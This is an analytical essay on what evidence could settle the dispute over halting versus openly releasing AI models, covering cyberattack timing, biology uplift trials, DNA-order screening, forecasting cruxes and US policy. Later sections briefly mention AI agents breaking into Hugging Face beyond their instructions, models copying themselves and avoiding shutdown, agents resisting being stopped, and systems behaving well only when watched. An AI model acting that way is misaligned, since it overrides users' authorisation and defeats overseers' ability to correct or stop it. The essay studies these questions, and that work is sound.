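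Delay makes any early verdict uncertain. After downloading a model, attackers have to learn to use it, find a target and break in. The victim then has to notice, and investigators have to publish what they find. Suppose break-ins began on the day of the release and continued at a steady rate for T days, and that half of them come to light within m days. The share that has come to light by day T is:

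1 − (1 − 0.5^(T/m)) / (0.693 × T/m)

When Lambert made his claim, T was 39 days. If m is 12 days, about as long as Mandiant's clients now take to detect an intruder, about 60 percent of the break-ins would have been detected by then. If m is 60 days, about 20 percent would have been. By October 30, when he wrote his reassessment, the shares would have risen to about 73 and 29 percent.

Thirty-nine quiet days were therefore reasonable evidence against a wave of attacks that victims notice at once, such as ransomware. They were much weaker evidence against espionage, where an intruder may stay hidden for a year. The calculation also favors Lambert, because it assumes that attackers started on the first day and that victims tell the public as soon as they find out. If criminals spent the first month learning to use the model, few break-ins would have been detectable by October 6, however dangerous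 the model was.

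## The same measures applied to biological threats

A company can often restore a wrecked server from a backup, and a software maker can send one repair to millions of machines in a day. Protecting people from a new pathogen takes much longer, because somebody has to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, and people have to agree to take it. Meanwhile the disease can spread to people the attacker never considered. One successful attack could do more harm than thousands of computer break-ins, so biology is important to the case for a halt, which requires only one technology to be too hard to defend against.

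But biology also has obstacles that software lacks. Anyone can copy a model's weights, whereas a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and suppliers can refuse orders. Successful attacks are exceedingly rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, partly because the few people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give them that expertise. He thinks there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it.

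### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they had before. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested legitimate laboratory work that resembles part of that work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

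Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

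The AI group did better on several secondary measures. About 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after finding that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

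A halt advocate might reply that small gains accumulate. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent stages, it would multiply the rate for the whole job by about 2.9. The trial gives some evidence against a gain that large, because the interval for the three core tasks together has an upper limit of 2.62. (The pooled estimate happens to have the same upper limit.) But a real project would have more stages, and the trial left out several, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

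#### What nine successes can settle

The main result should change people's minds a little. Nine people finished, four with AI and five without. That split would occur about 25 percent of the time if AI makes no difference, and about 11 percent of the time if AI doubles a beginner's odds of finishing. Suppose these are the only two possibilities. A halt advocate who was 90 percent sure of the doubling should now be 79 percent sure, and a diffusion advocate who gave it a 10 percent chance should lower that to about 4 percent. The gap between them would narrow from 80 points to 75.

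The same evidence would reduce confidence more in a prediction of a larger effect. Someone who was 90 percent sure that AI triples the odds should now be about 59 percent sure.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. They estimate that, at the lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. An 80 percent chance would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

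In other ways the trial is a good model for a measure that could settle the dispute. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The money came partly from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and partly from Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological catastrophes. If these funders had a preferred result, they probably didn't prefer the same one.

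#### Whether newer models would do better

The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026, so the best evidence about beginners concerns models that are now well out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

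Tests on computers give a very different impression. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based tasks as beginners with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22 percent, beginners with AI averaged 28 percent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The beginners evidently fell well short of what the models could do alone.

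How long the trial's result stays relevant depends on why the models helped so little. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the main barrier is skill that biologists learn at the bench from a mentor, such as handling tiny amounts of liquid. If she is right, a model that knows more biology won't help a beginner much more. But experts had expected growing cells to depend heavily on such skill, and over half of the internet group learned to do it without a mentor.

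The models also often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found frequent errors, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. The trial therefore supports diffusion partly because of faults that developers are trying to fix. But even if halt advocates dismiss it, they still have no laboratory result showing a large gain.

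### How long a countermeasure takes

The biological counterpart of a patch is a test, treatment or vaccine. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort prompted by that pandemic, aims to have all three available within 100 days in the next pandemic.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks progress on the 100 Days Mission, and its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) calls the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding fell again in fiscal year 2024, and in 2025 the United States closed its main program for better Covid-19 vaccines and a network of centers developing antiviral drugs. IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) describes treatments as the critical gap and reports that most candidate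 products remain at Phase 1, the first small safety trials in people. But platforms such as mRNA, which let developers adapt an existing vaccine design to a new virus, kept advancing, and more African countries acquired strong drug regulators.

This measure meets the requirement that both camps agree on which direction is better, since everyone wants a shorter wait. But nobody can observe the wait until a pandemic begins, so the IPPS scorecard tracks inputs, namely funding, products in development and the rules for approving them. A country could improve on all of these and still lose weeks because two agencies each expected the other to act. IPPS says the systems for rapid activation have not been tested enough.

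Drills would come closer to measuring the delay itself. Without warning, developers could receive the genome of an unfamiliar but harmless virus, then report how many days they took to produce doses ready for a safety trial. An independent body would have to run the drills every year or two. IPPS may not be able to do this because its mandate ends in March 2027, and it is still looking for a permanent host for its scorecard.

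#### The days before anyone notices

The 100 days begin only when somebody recognizes the threat. If infections double every week, a four-week delay means 16 times as many people have caught the disease when vaccine work starts. Another 100 days at that rate would multiply infections about 20,000 times, so even a vaccine that arrives on schedule would come too late without masks, clean air or other measures that slow the spread.

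Public health agencies often use the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to begin an effective response. Averages of these times would be useful, but like the average time to exploit, they leave out undetected cases and can look worse when investigation improves. IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) lists mpox, Ebola, Marburg and several other outbreaks of 2025 as evidence of persistent weaknesses in early detection. Those outbreaks were natural, whereas an attacker might choose a place with poor surveillance, or several places at once.

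The head start that restricted models give defenders, four to seven months in computer security, would also be less useful here. Mozilla could search Firefox for flaws before attackers had an equivalent model, but a vaccine developer can't finish a vaccine for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Governments could use the time to build defenses that work against many pathogens, such as stocks of respirators, or to close gaps in controls on the supply of synthetic DNA.

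### How many dangerous DNA orders get through

Scientists routinely order custom DNA online. Many suppliers compare each order with lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. The residual attack success of this defense is the share of dangerous orders that a supplier would fill.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could disguise such orders. Working only on computers, they used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of the variants got past the screening. The researchers and the companies then updated the software, which caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to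 GlobalSpec.

These two results aren't directly comparable, because "thousands" is out of all 75,000 variants, while the 3 percent applies only to those the researchers considered most dangerous. Nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked as proteins. Still, the episode went well for defenders, because they found the weakness first and suppliers could install the repair centrally, without the public having to do anything.

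Wittmann and colleagues tested only what happens to orders that are screened. According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative), the members of a voluntary industry consortium screen their orders and have about 80 percent of the world market, so roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gives the same share and attributes it to expert estimates, so the two figures may well have a common origin. Some suppliers outside the consortium may also screen, which would make the unscreened share smaller.

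Taking both figures at face value, the chance that a randomly placed dangerous order gets through is:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.03 ≈ 0.22

Perfect screening software would lower this chance only to 20 percent, while extending today's software to every supplier would lower it to 3 percent. But an attacker wouldn't choose a supplier at random. If it were easy to tell which companies don't screen, a well-informed attacker's chance of success would be close to 100 percent, whatever the average.

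In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio set two targets for 2030: more than 80 percent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Alexanian also worked on the screening study. If the 90 percent refers to companies that screen, just meeting both targets would mean reliable screening at about 72 percent of companies. IBBIS, an organization that promotes safeguards in the life sciences, has identified more than 700 suppliers in 81 countries, so about 200 could still lack reliable screening. These suppliers may be small, but an attacker would need only one of them to fill an order.

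#### A public test that attackers can't use

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that could produce much better data. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test both the software and the suppliers with simulated attacks. Until now, suppliers have largely vouched for their own screening. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

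Congress could extend the rules to everyone. Researchers and technology developers with "a wide range of views" on AI policy ask legislators to do so in *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep access to American customers. Someone who wants a halt and someone who wants open-weight models can both support screening while disagreeing about the offense–defense balance.

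Outsiders should be able to check a measure meant to settle the dispute, but attackers could use a public list of suppliers that failed the tests to decide where to order. This conflict hardly arises with browsers. Monrad and colleagues want to keep bad actors uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. NIST could publish the overall share of test orders that succeeded, weighted by supplier size, and let a few cleared outsiders inspect the details.

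The tests will also have to change over time. Monrad and colleagues warn that new laboratory techniques and more capable AI agents have already made some current screening inadequate, and that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped. A supplier that passes the same test every year could still be becoming less able to stop real attackers.

### Why there is no cost ratio for biology

Defenders publish many of their costs. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness, including vaccines, early warning and protective equipment. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Much of the companies' share is computing and credits for using their models, which may cost them less than the stated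 value. These budgets don't show how much protection the money buys.

Simple equipment is easier to price once somebody decides whom to protect. Suppose a government buys reusable respirators at $40 each for 50 million essential workers. They would cost $2 billion, or $200 million a year if they last ten years, plus storage and fitting. Cleaning the air in schools, offices and trains would probably cost far more, but it would also reduce ordinary colds and flu, so only part of the cost should count as defense against attacks.

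No responsible researcher can publish a matching figure for the attacker's costs. A credible estimate would have to list the materials, equipment and skills needed, along with the shortcuts that work, and this would help anyone planning an attack. Checking the estimate would mean doing much of the attacker's work. Governments may have secret estimates, but neither camp could examine them. The cost ratio therefore can't settle the dispute in biology, even if defenders count their own spending carefully.

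Governments can decide which defenses to buy without settling the offense–defense dispute. Suppose a severe pandemic would cost $10 trillion and a package of defenses costs $10 billion a year. The package pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by at least 0.1 percentage points, or if it limits the damage enough to save an average of $10 billion a year. The calculation is the same whether the pandemic is natural or deliberate.

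### Why years without an attack are weak evidence

Counts of actual harm are hard to interpret in computer security, even though attacks happen every day, and in biology there is almost nothing to count. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, but argues that the question should stay open.

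Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1 percent without AI, and someone thinks it equally likely that AI has raised it to 5 percent or not changed it. A year without an attack has a 95 percent chance of occurring if AI raised the risk and a 99 percent chance if it didn't, so after one such year the person's confidence that AI raised the risk should fall from 50 percent to 49 percent. After ten years without an attack, it should be about 40 percent. It would take 54 years without an attack to bring it down to 10 percent, and if the risk really were 5 percent a year, there would be a 94 percent chance of an attack in that time.

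A single attack would raise the same person's confidence from 50 percent to 83 percent, even if investigators never learned whether the attacker had used AI. So the record can change people's minds quickly only after a disaster. Years without an attack give diffusion advocates little support, but halt advocates can't treat the lack of contrary evidence as support for their own view.

AI developers have already had to make decisions without such evidence. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several added safeguards to their models in 2025 because tests before release couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons. The report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive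 data.

Measures that can change before an attack are therefore more useful in biology than in computer security. Screening tests carry over best, because inspectors can place hundreds of simulated orders a year without harming anyone. Laboratory trials also carry over if researchers can afford several hundred participants and repeat the trials with new models before developers release the weights, as does the time to a countermeasure if governments hold realistic drills.

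Screening could also yield a rough count of attempted attacks. The new American policy requires screeners to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Like the number of software flaws, the number of reports would be ambiguous on its own, since a rise could mean more attackers or better screening. NIST's tests could help separate the two. Suppose investigators confirm 18 malicious orders in one year, when screeners catch 60 percent of disguised test orders, and 27 in the next, when they catch 90 percent. The estimated number of attempts is 30 in both years, so better detection explains the whole increase. The estimate would miss orders placed with suppliers that don't screen, and it would be wrong if real attackers disguised their orders better than the testers did.

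## Which readings would change either side's mind

Better data on screening, patching or losses will settle little if each side would keep its views whatever the data showed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, examined this problem in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a joint investigation by people who disagree. Its paper, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, describes 22 participants who differed sharply over the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) by 2100.

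Eleven of the 22 participants were skeptics, mostly "superforecasters" with unusually good records of predicting world events. The other eleven were worried experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which were questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. These were usually questions that events would answer by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

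Views hardly changed. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried experts' fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the skeptics' arguments. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

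One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried expert by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Some arithmetic helps explain why the figure is so small. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 25 percent and a skeptic puts it at 1 percent, and both think there is a 20 percent chance that the answer to a crux will be yes. A yes would lower the expert's estimate to 6.2 percent and raise the skeptic's to 3.4 percent. A no would raise the expert's to 29.7 percent and lower the skeptic's to 0.4 percent. (The institute gives these figures as two separate examples of an informative question.) The average gap after the answer is:

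0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 ≈ 24

A consistent person can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they should change it now. So if two people give a crux the same probability, learning the answer will, on average, leave them as far apart as they started, unless it would make them swap sides. The two camps must therefore expect different readings from a measure if it is to settle their dispute.

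The worried experts' best cruxes were mostly about preventing misalignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Data on the offense–defense balance would therefore probably move the skeptics more than the worried experts. This evidence is limited because the sample was only 22 people, and they were forecasting extinction, not damage to hospitals. People might converge faster on a narrower question.

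Even a good crux can fail because of its wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary complained that one criterion for the METR question, infiltrating secured computing clusters, seemed much harder to meet than the others. People who accepted the crux in 2023 could reasonably disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts.

People can also agree on policy without agreeing on probabilities. One skeptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance of the same outcome. The skeptics and the worried experts were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm of some kind in the next thousand years, with median estimates of 30 percent and 40 percent respectively.

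### When both worldviews predict the same future

Another attempt began in July 2025 at a CSET workshop. Some participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They included an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent, and Kapoor, who with Narayanan expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both teams signed and Asterisk published.

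Both sides think AI systems could beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that in 2029 AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. High benchmark scores and embarrassing failures are therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two views, although people regularly cite them. Both sides also agree that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and that using AI can help defenders respond to cyberattacks.

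The signatories disagree about "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The three who co-wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival, later than they estimated when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon. Its arrival would distinguish between the two views, but a government that waited for it would be too late to decide whether to allow it.

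*AI 2027* doesn't necessarily support a halt, but it raises the same concern as halt advocates about losing control of AI. The same team's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. It also objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and giving them less priority. A fall in ransomware losses wouldn't resolve either objection.

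The signers of the joint statement said they were working on measures that would distinguish the two futures earlier. Kapoor has also helped start CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), in which 17 researchers give AI systems long, messy jobs in the real world. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report that in the first experiment an AI agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to fix one of them. The researchers told Apple a month before publishing, because the same ability could flood the store with spam.

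The delay gave the defender a short head start. A few realistic trials like this can show that something is possible but not how often an attack would succeed, so they could only supplement the larger tests.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) ask what people would need whichever view is right. They propose a society in which humans keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and a security arrangement stable enough to let governments build that society. These goals could help opponents agree on a plan, but not on how to interpret future attack data.

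### What each side has said would change its mind

Narayanan and Kapoor have been the most explicit about what would change their minds. If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, they write, "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". They also say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly. Both conditions concern the pace of AI progress. On misuse, they accept that restrictions could make sense if the offense–defense balance in computer security changed, but they haven't said how much it would have to change or who would measure it.

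Lambert, who argued that an open-weight Mythos would have been "more or less fine", gives a less formal condition. He describes a "fine line" between technology companies having to work extra hard on security and "public infrastructure is actually going down". Presumably he would change his mind in the second case. But a halt advocate could say that Britain's 32 shutdowns in October crossed the line, while Lambert could call them sensible precautions. He would need to specify how many services must go down, for how long, and whether precautionary shutdowns count.

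Buterin's condition for a "soft pause" is that legal liability proves too weak. That condition is also open to interpretation, because he does not specify how much harm would meet it.

The worried experts in the forecasting study said they would be less worried if nobody had found the dangerous abilities in the METR question by 2030, because AI would then have improved for years without those abilities appearing. The skeptics wanted real-world demonstrations and gave little weight to theoretical arguments. The METR question is unusual because one answer would raise the skeptics' estimates and the other would lower the worried experts'.

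Scher and colleagues' proposal for a halt relies partly on dangerous capabilities being unpredictable. If forecasters published predictions of these capabilities before each major model and were usually right, the case for acting early would weaken. Scher and colleagues' concern about controlling a superintelligent system would remain.

### Why good news about misuse persuades few halt advocates

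Many halt advocates mainly fear losing control of AI systems that nobody has built yet, so a fall in ransomware losses wouldn't reassure them. In the joint statement, even Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations don't detect.

If data showing little harm from misuse wouldn't lower a halt advocate's confidence, data showing serious harm shouldn't raise it. Someone who would have dismissed an October with little misuse as irrelevant shouldn't cite PHP2Shell as a reason for a halt. Many halt advocates do use misuse as a second argument, and they should be willing to say what result would count against it.

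Diffusion advocates can also measure something closer to loss of control, such as how often agents act outside their instructions, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. AI developers could report how many times per million tasks their agents go beyond what users authorized, how long it takes someone to notice, and how often the agents resist being stopped. If those numbers fell as models improved, halt advocates would have evidence about the danger they care about most. They could still object that a sufficiently capable system would behave well while people were watching, so the numbers would have to cover agents that didn't know anyone was monitoring them.

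### Why a bad year persuades few diffusion advocates

Diffusion advocates generally expect a difficult transition in which AI exposes old flaws faster than people can fix them, after which software will be safer than before. On this view, a bad year is partly a sign that flaws are being fixed. When Lambert mentions a report that cyberattack responders were under strain in October, he adds that this "seems like the system working".

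A bad year is weak evidence that offense dominates if a difficult transition for defenders would also make one likely. Suppose a diffusion advocate thinks there is a 10 percent chance that offense dominates. They put the chance of a bad 2027 at 90 percent if it does, and at 70 percent if defenders are instead going through a difficult transition. By Bayes' rule, a bad 2027 should raise their estimate that offense dominates only to 12.5 percent.

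A halt advocate can answer by asking when the transition will end and what will improve first. If defenders are going to win, repairs should speed up before losses fall. The median time to a full patch was 43 days in the latest edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report. If it is above 43 days in the 2029 edition, after three more years of AI tools, it will be hard to maintain that organizations are adapting. A diffusion advocate who thinks 2029 is too soon would need to name a later year.

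The expectation of recovery comes from computer security. An engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone learned from it, so someone can reasonably accept a harmful transition for software but reject one for models that would help design pathogens.

### The measures side by side

The table compares how well each measure could serve as evidence for deciding between the two camps. The last column assumes that people have said beforehand how they would respond.

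| Measure | Who publishes it | How often | Is the good direction agreed? | How easily gamed | Whom it could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | Nobody, in full | Not yet | Yes, for a fixed task | Very, by choosing which costs to include | Either side, if both pick the task |
| Head start of restricted models | AISI, Epoch AI, CAISI | Irregularly | Partly, since it also keeps tools from some defenders | Somewhat, by tuning models to public tests | People who favor a compromise |
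| Time to exploit | Mandiant | Yearly | No | Somewhat | Neither |
| Time to patch | Verizon | Yearly | Yes | Somewhat, since the list of flaws changes | Diffusion advocates, if it keeps rising |
| Attacks built from visible fixes | Epoch AI | Once | Yes | Hard, because others can rerun it | Diffusion advocates |
| Jailbreaks of restricted models | FAR.AI, AISI | As new models appear | Yes | Easily, if the attacks never change | Halt advocates who worry about misuse |
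| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI, Alias Robotics | Irregularly | Yes | Somewhat, by using unrealistic defenses | Either side |
| Recorded losses | Cyentia, Chainalysis | Yearly or less | Yes | Hard, but many victims stay silent | Diffusion advocates, after an extreme year |
| Dangerous DNA orders filled | NIST, under the new policy | Not yet | Yes | Hard, if inspectors vary the tests | Either side, on biology |
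| Uplift in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues | Once | Yes | Hard, if registered in advance | Either side, with more participants |

Most of the annual figures come from companies that sell security products, and they contain little about AI in particular. The tests that are easiest to interpret have usually been run only once, and cost doesn't fully explain why. Epoch AI paid about $1,000 in computing for each Firefox attack after building the setup, so repeating the test on every major release would cost less than many companies spend on a single security audit. Governments could fund such a series, and the United States has twice made plans to track the risks itself.

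### What happened to the American plan of 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, concluded in July 2024 that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict open-weight models or to rule out restricting them later. NTIA's *Recommendations* therefore proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act when the risks crossed them. The government would keep a list of possible harms, including unlikely ones, and choose early indicators for each harm, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

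NTIA also wanted the government to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time before a capability reaches an open-weight model, because restrictions work best then. It warned that banning releases immediately would cut off some of the evidence governments needed.

NTIA's *Appendix* uses a grid of two indicators to show how a decision might work for a weapon built with help from AI. The first is how much training someone needs to use the model for this purpose, from a specialized doctorate down to none. The second is how hard the materials are to get, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. If a hobbyist could use the model but only regulated suppliers sold the materials, the *Appendix* recommends restricting the models. If the user needed a specialized master's degree and suppliers faced no legal restrictions, it suggests restricting either the models or the materials.

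NTIA meant this only as an example, but it improves on most of the public argument by connecting a reading to a response in advance. It also makes the evidence sound easier to get than it is. To place a model in the grid, experts would have to know whether a hobbyist could do the work with its help. In the laboratory trial, too few of the 153 beginners finished to show even whether AI had helped them.

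NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the work, and the government doesn't appear to have published the list of harms and thresholds. Some of the monitoring continued. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA expected to test leading models, became CAISI, which estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the best restricted models by about four months. That estimate measures the policymaking runway, but nobody in government had said publicly what should happen if the runway fell to four months.

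### A secret threshold

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on June 2, 2026, after Mythos had made the risk to computer security hard to ignore. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which AI systems are "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities. Agencies had until August 1 to define the term, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a particular model qualifies.

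Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that Trump postponed a signing planned for May 21 because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

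An important strength of the arrangement is that officials can test a model while the developer can still postpone its release. But 30 days is long enough to find a problem and often too short to fix it, as the PHP team's 71 days suggest. The order also gives a Chinese developer such as Z.ai no reason to take part, so the American government would probably have learned about GLM-5.3 when everyone else did.

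Keeping the results secret makes them almost useless for settling a public dispute. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries learn which exploits the government can detect. But she notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. Researchers outside government won't know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people shouldn't have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith".

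The NSA could keep the test questions secret and still publish, for each model, the date of the test, whether the model crossed the threshold, and how many months had passed since the first model crossed it. A few cleared researchers from both camps could check the test.

The order may produce better data elsewhere. It directs the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate with AI companies and with operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities on finding and patching flaws. Repair times matter most for these operators, and public data on them are thinnest. If the Treasury published how many days each kind of operator took to install a fix, the figures could show whether the transition was ending, which would support diffusion advocates, or continuing, which would support halt advocates.

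### Expert judgment in place of measurement

Without an accepted measure, governments rely on experts. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026), by Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna, concludes that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term and could favor defenders later. AI can compress the work of finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people into fewer, faster steps. Defenders have to check alarms, coordinate several teams and avoid interrupting services, and AI can't speed up this work as easily.

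This is a plausible account of why repair lags behind discovery, and it fits the PHP case well. The paper also relies on the familiar argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once, which Bliss repeats in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026). Lohn's point about layered defenses weakens that argument.

The rapid consultation doesn't claim to have measured the offense–defense balance. The Academies had asked which metrics could track the attacker–defender advantage, "given the current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity". The consultation reports that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend. Because of its format, it doesn't include formal findings or recommendations.

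Both camps can quote the consultation. Halt advocates can cite the near-term danger and the view that controlling access might buy time, while diffusion advocates can cite the conclusion that long-term security depends more on resilience than on restricting access. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that England calls the short-term outlook "concerning" and is "cautiously optimistic" about the longer term. Because the consultation's summary doesn't say when the near term ends, either good or bad outcomes in 2028 would be consistent with that judgment.

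Expert judgment is easier to check when it includes a timeframe. In June, the Five Eyes agencies warned, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in The Cipher Brief). The release of GLM-5.3 proved them right about how soon capable models would be widely available, but they didn't say how much harm would follow, which is what the two camps disagree about.

### An illustration: a test both sides could sign

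The following agreement and its numbers are invented. A halt advocate who is worried about misuse and a diffusion advocate disagree about whether attackers with free AI models will be able to overwhelm small hospitals and water utilities. The halt advocate puts the probability at 90 percent, and the diffusion advocate puts it at 10 percent.

| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Measure | How many of 40 networks an AI agent takes over in at most ten attempts each |
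| Networks | Copies of 40 real ones, drawn at random from small hospitals and utilities that volunteer; a copy changes only when its owner changes the original |
| Attacker | The open-weight model that scores highest on AISI's tests on September 1, 2027, starting from the internet |
| Threshold | 20 or more networks taken over |
| Date | Results by December 1, 2027 |
| Judge | AISI, with a laboratory that both parties accept repeating the test on ten networks |
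| Halt advocate's forecast | 74 percent chance of reaching the threshold |
| Diffusion advocate's forecast | 26 percent chance of reaching the threshold |

The forecasts follow from a further agreement. Both parties think the result has an 80 percent chance of reaching the threshold if the disputed claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. The halt advocate's forecast is therefore:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

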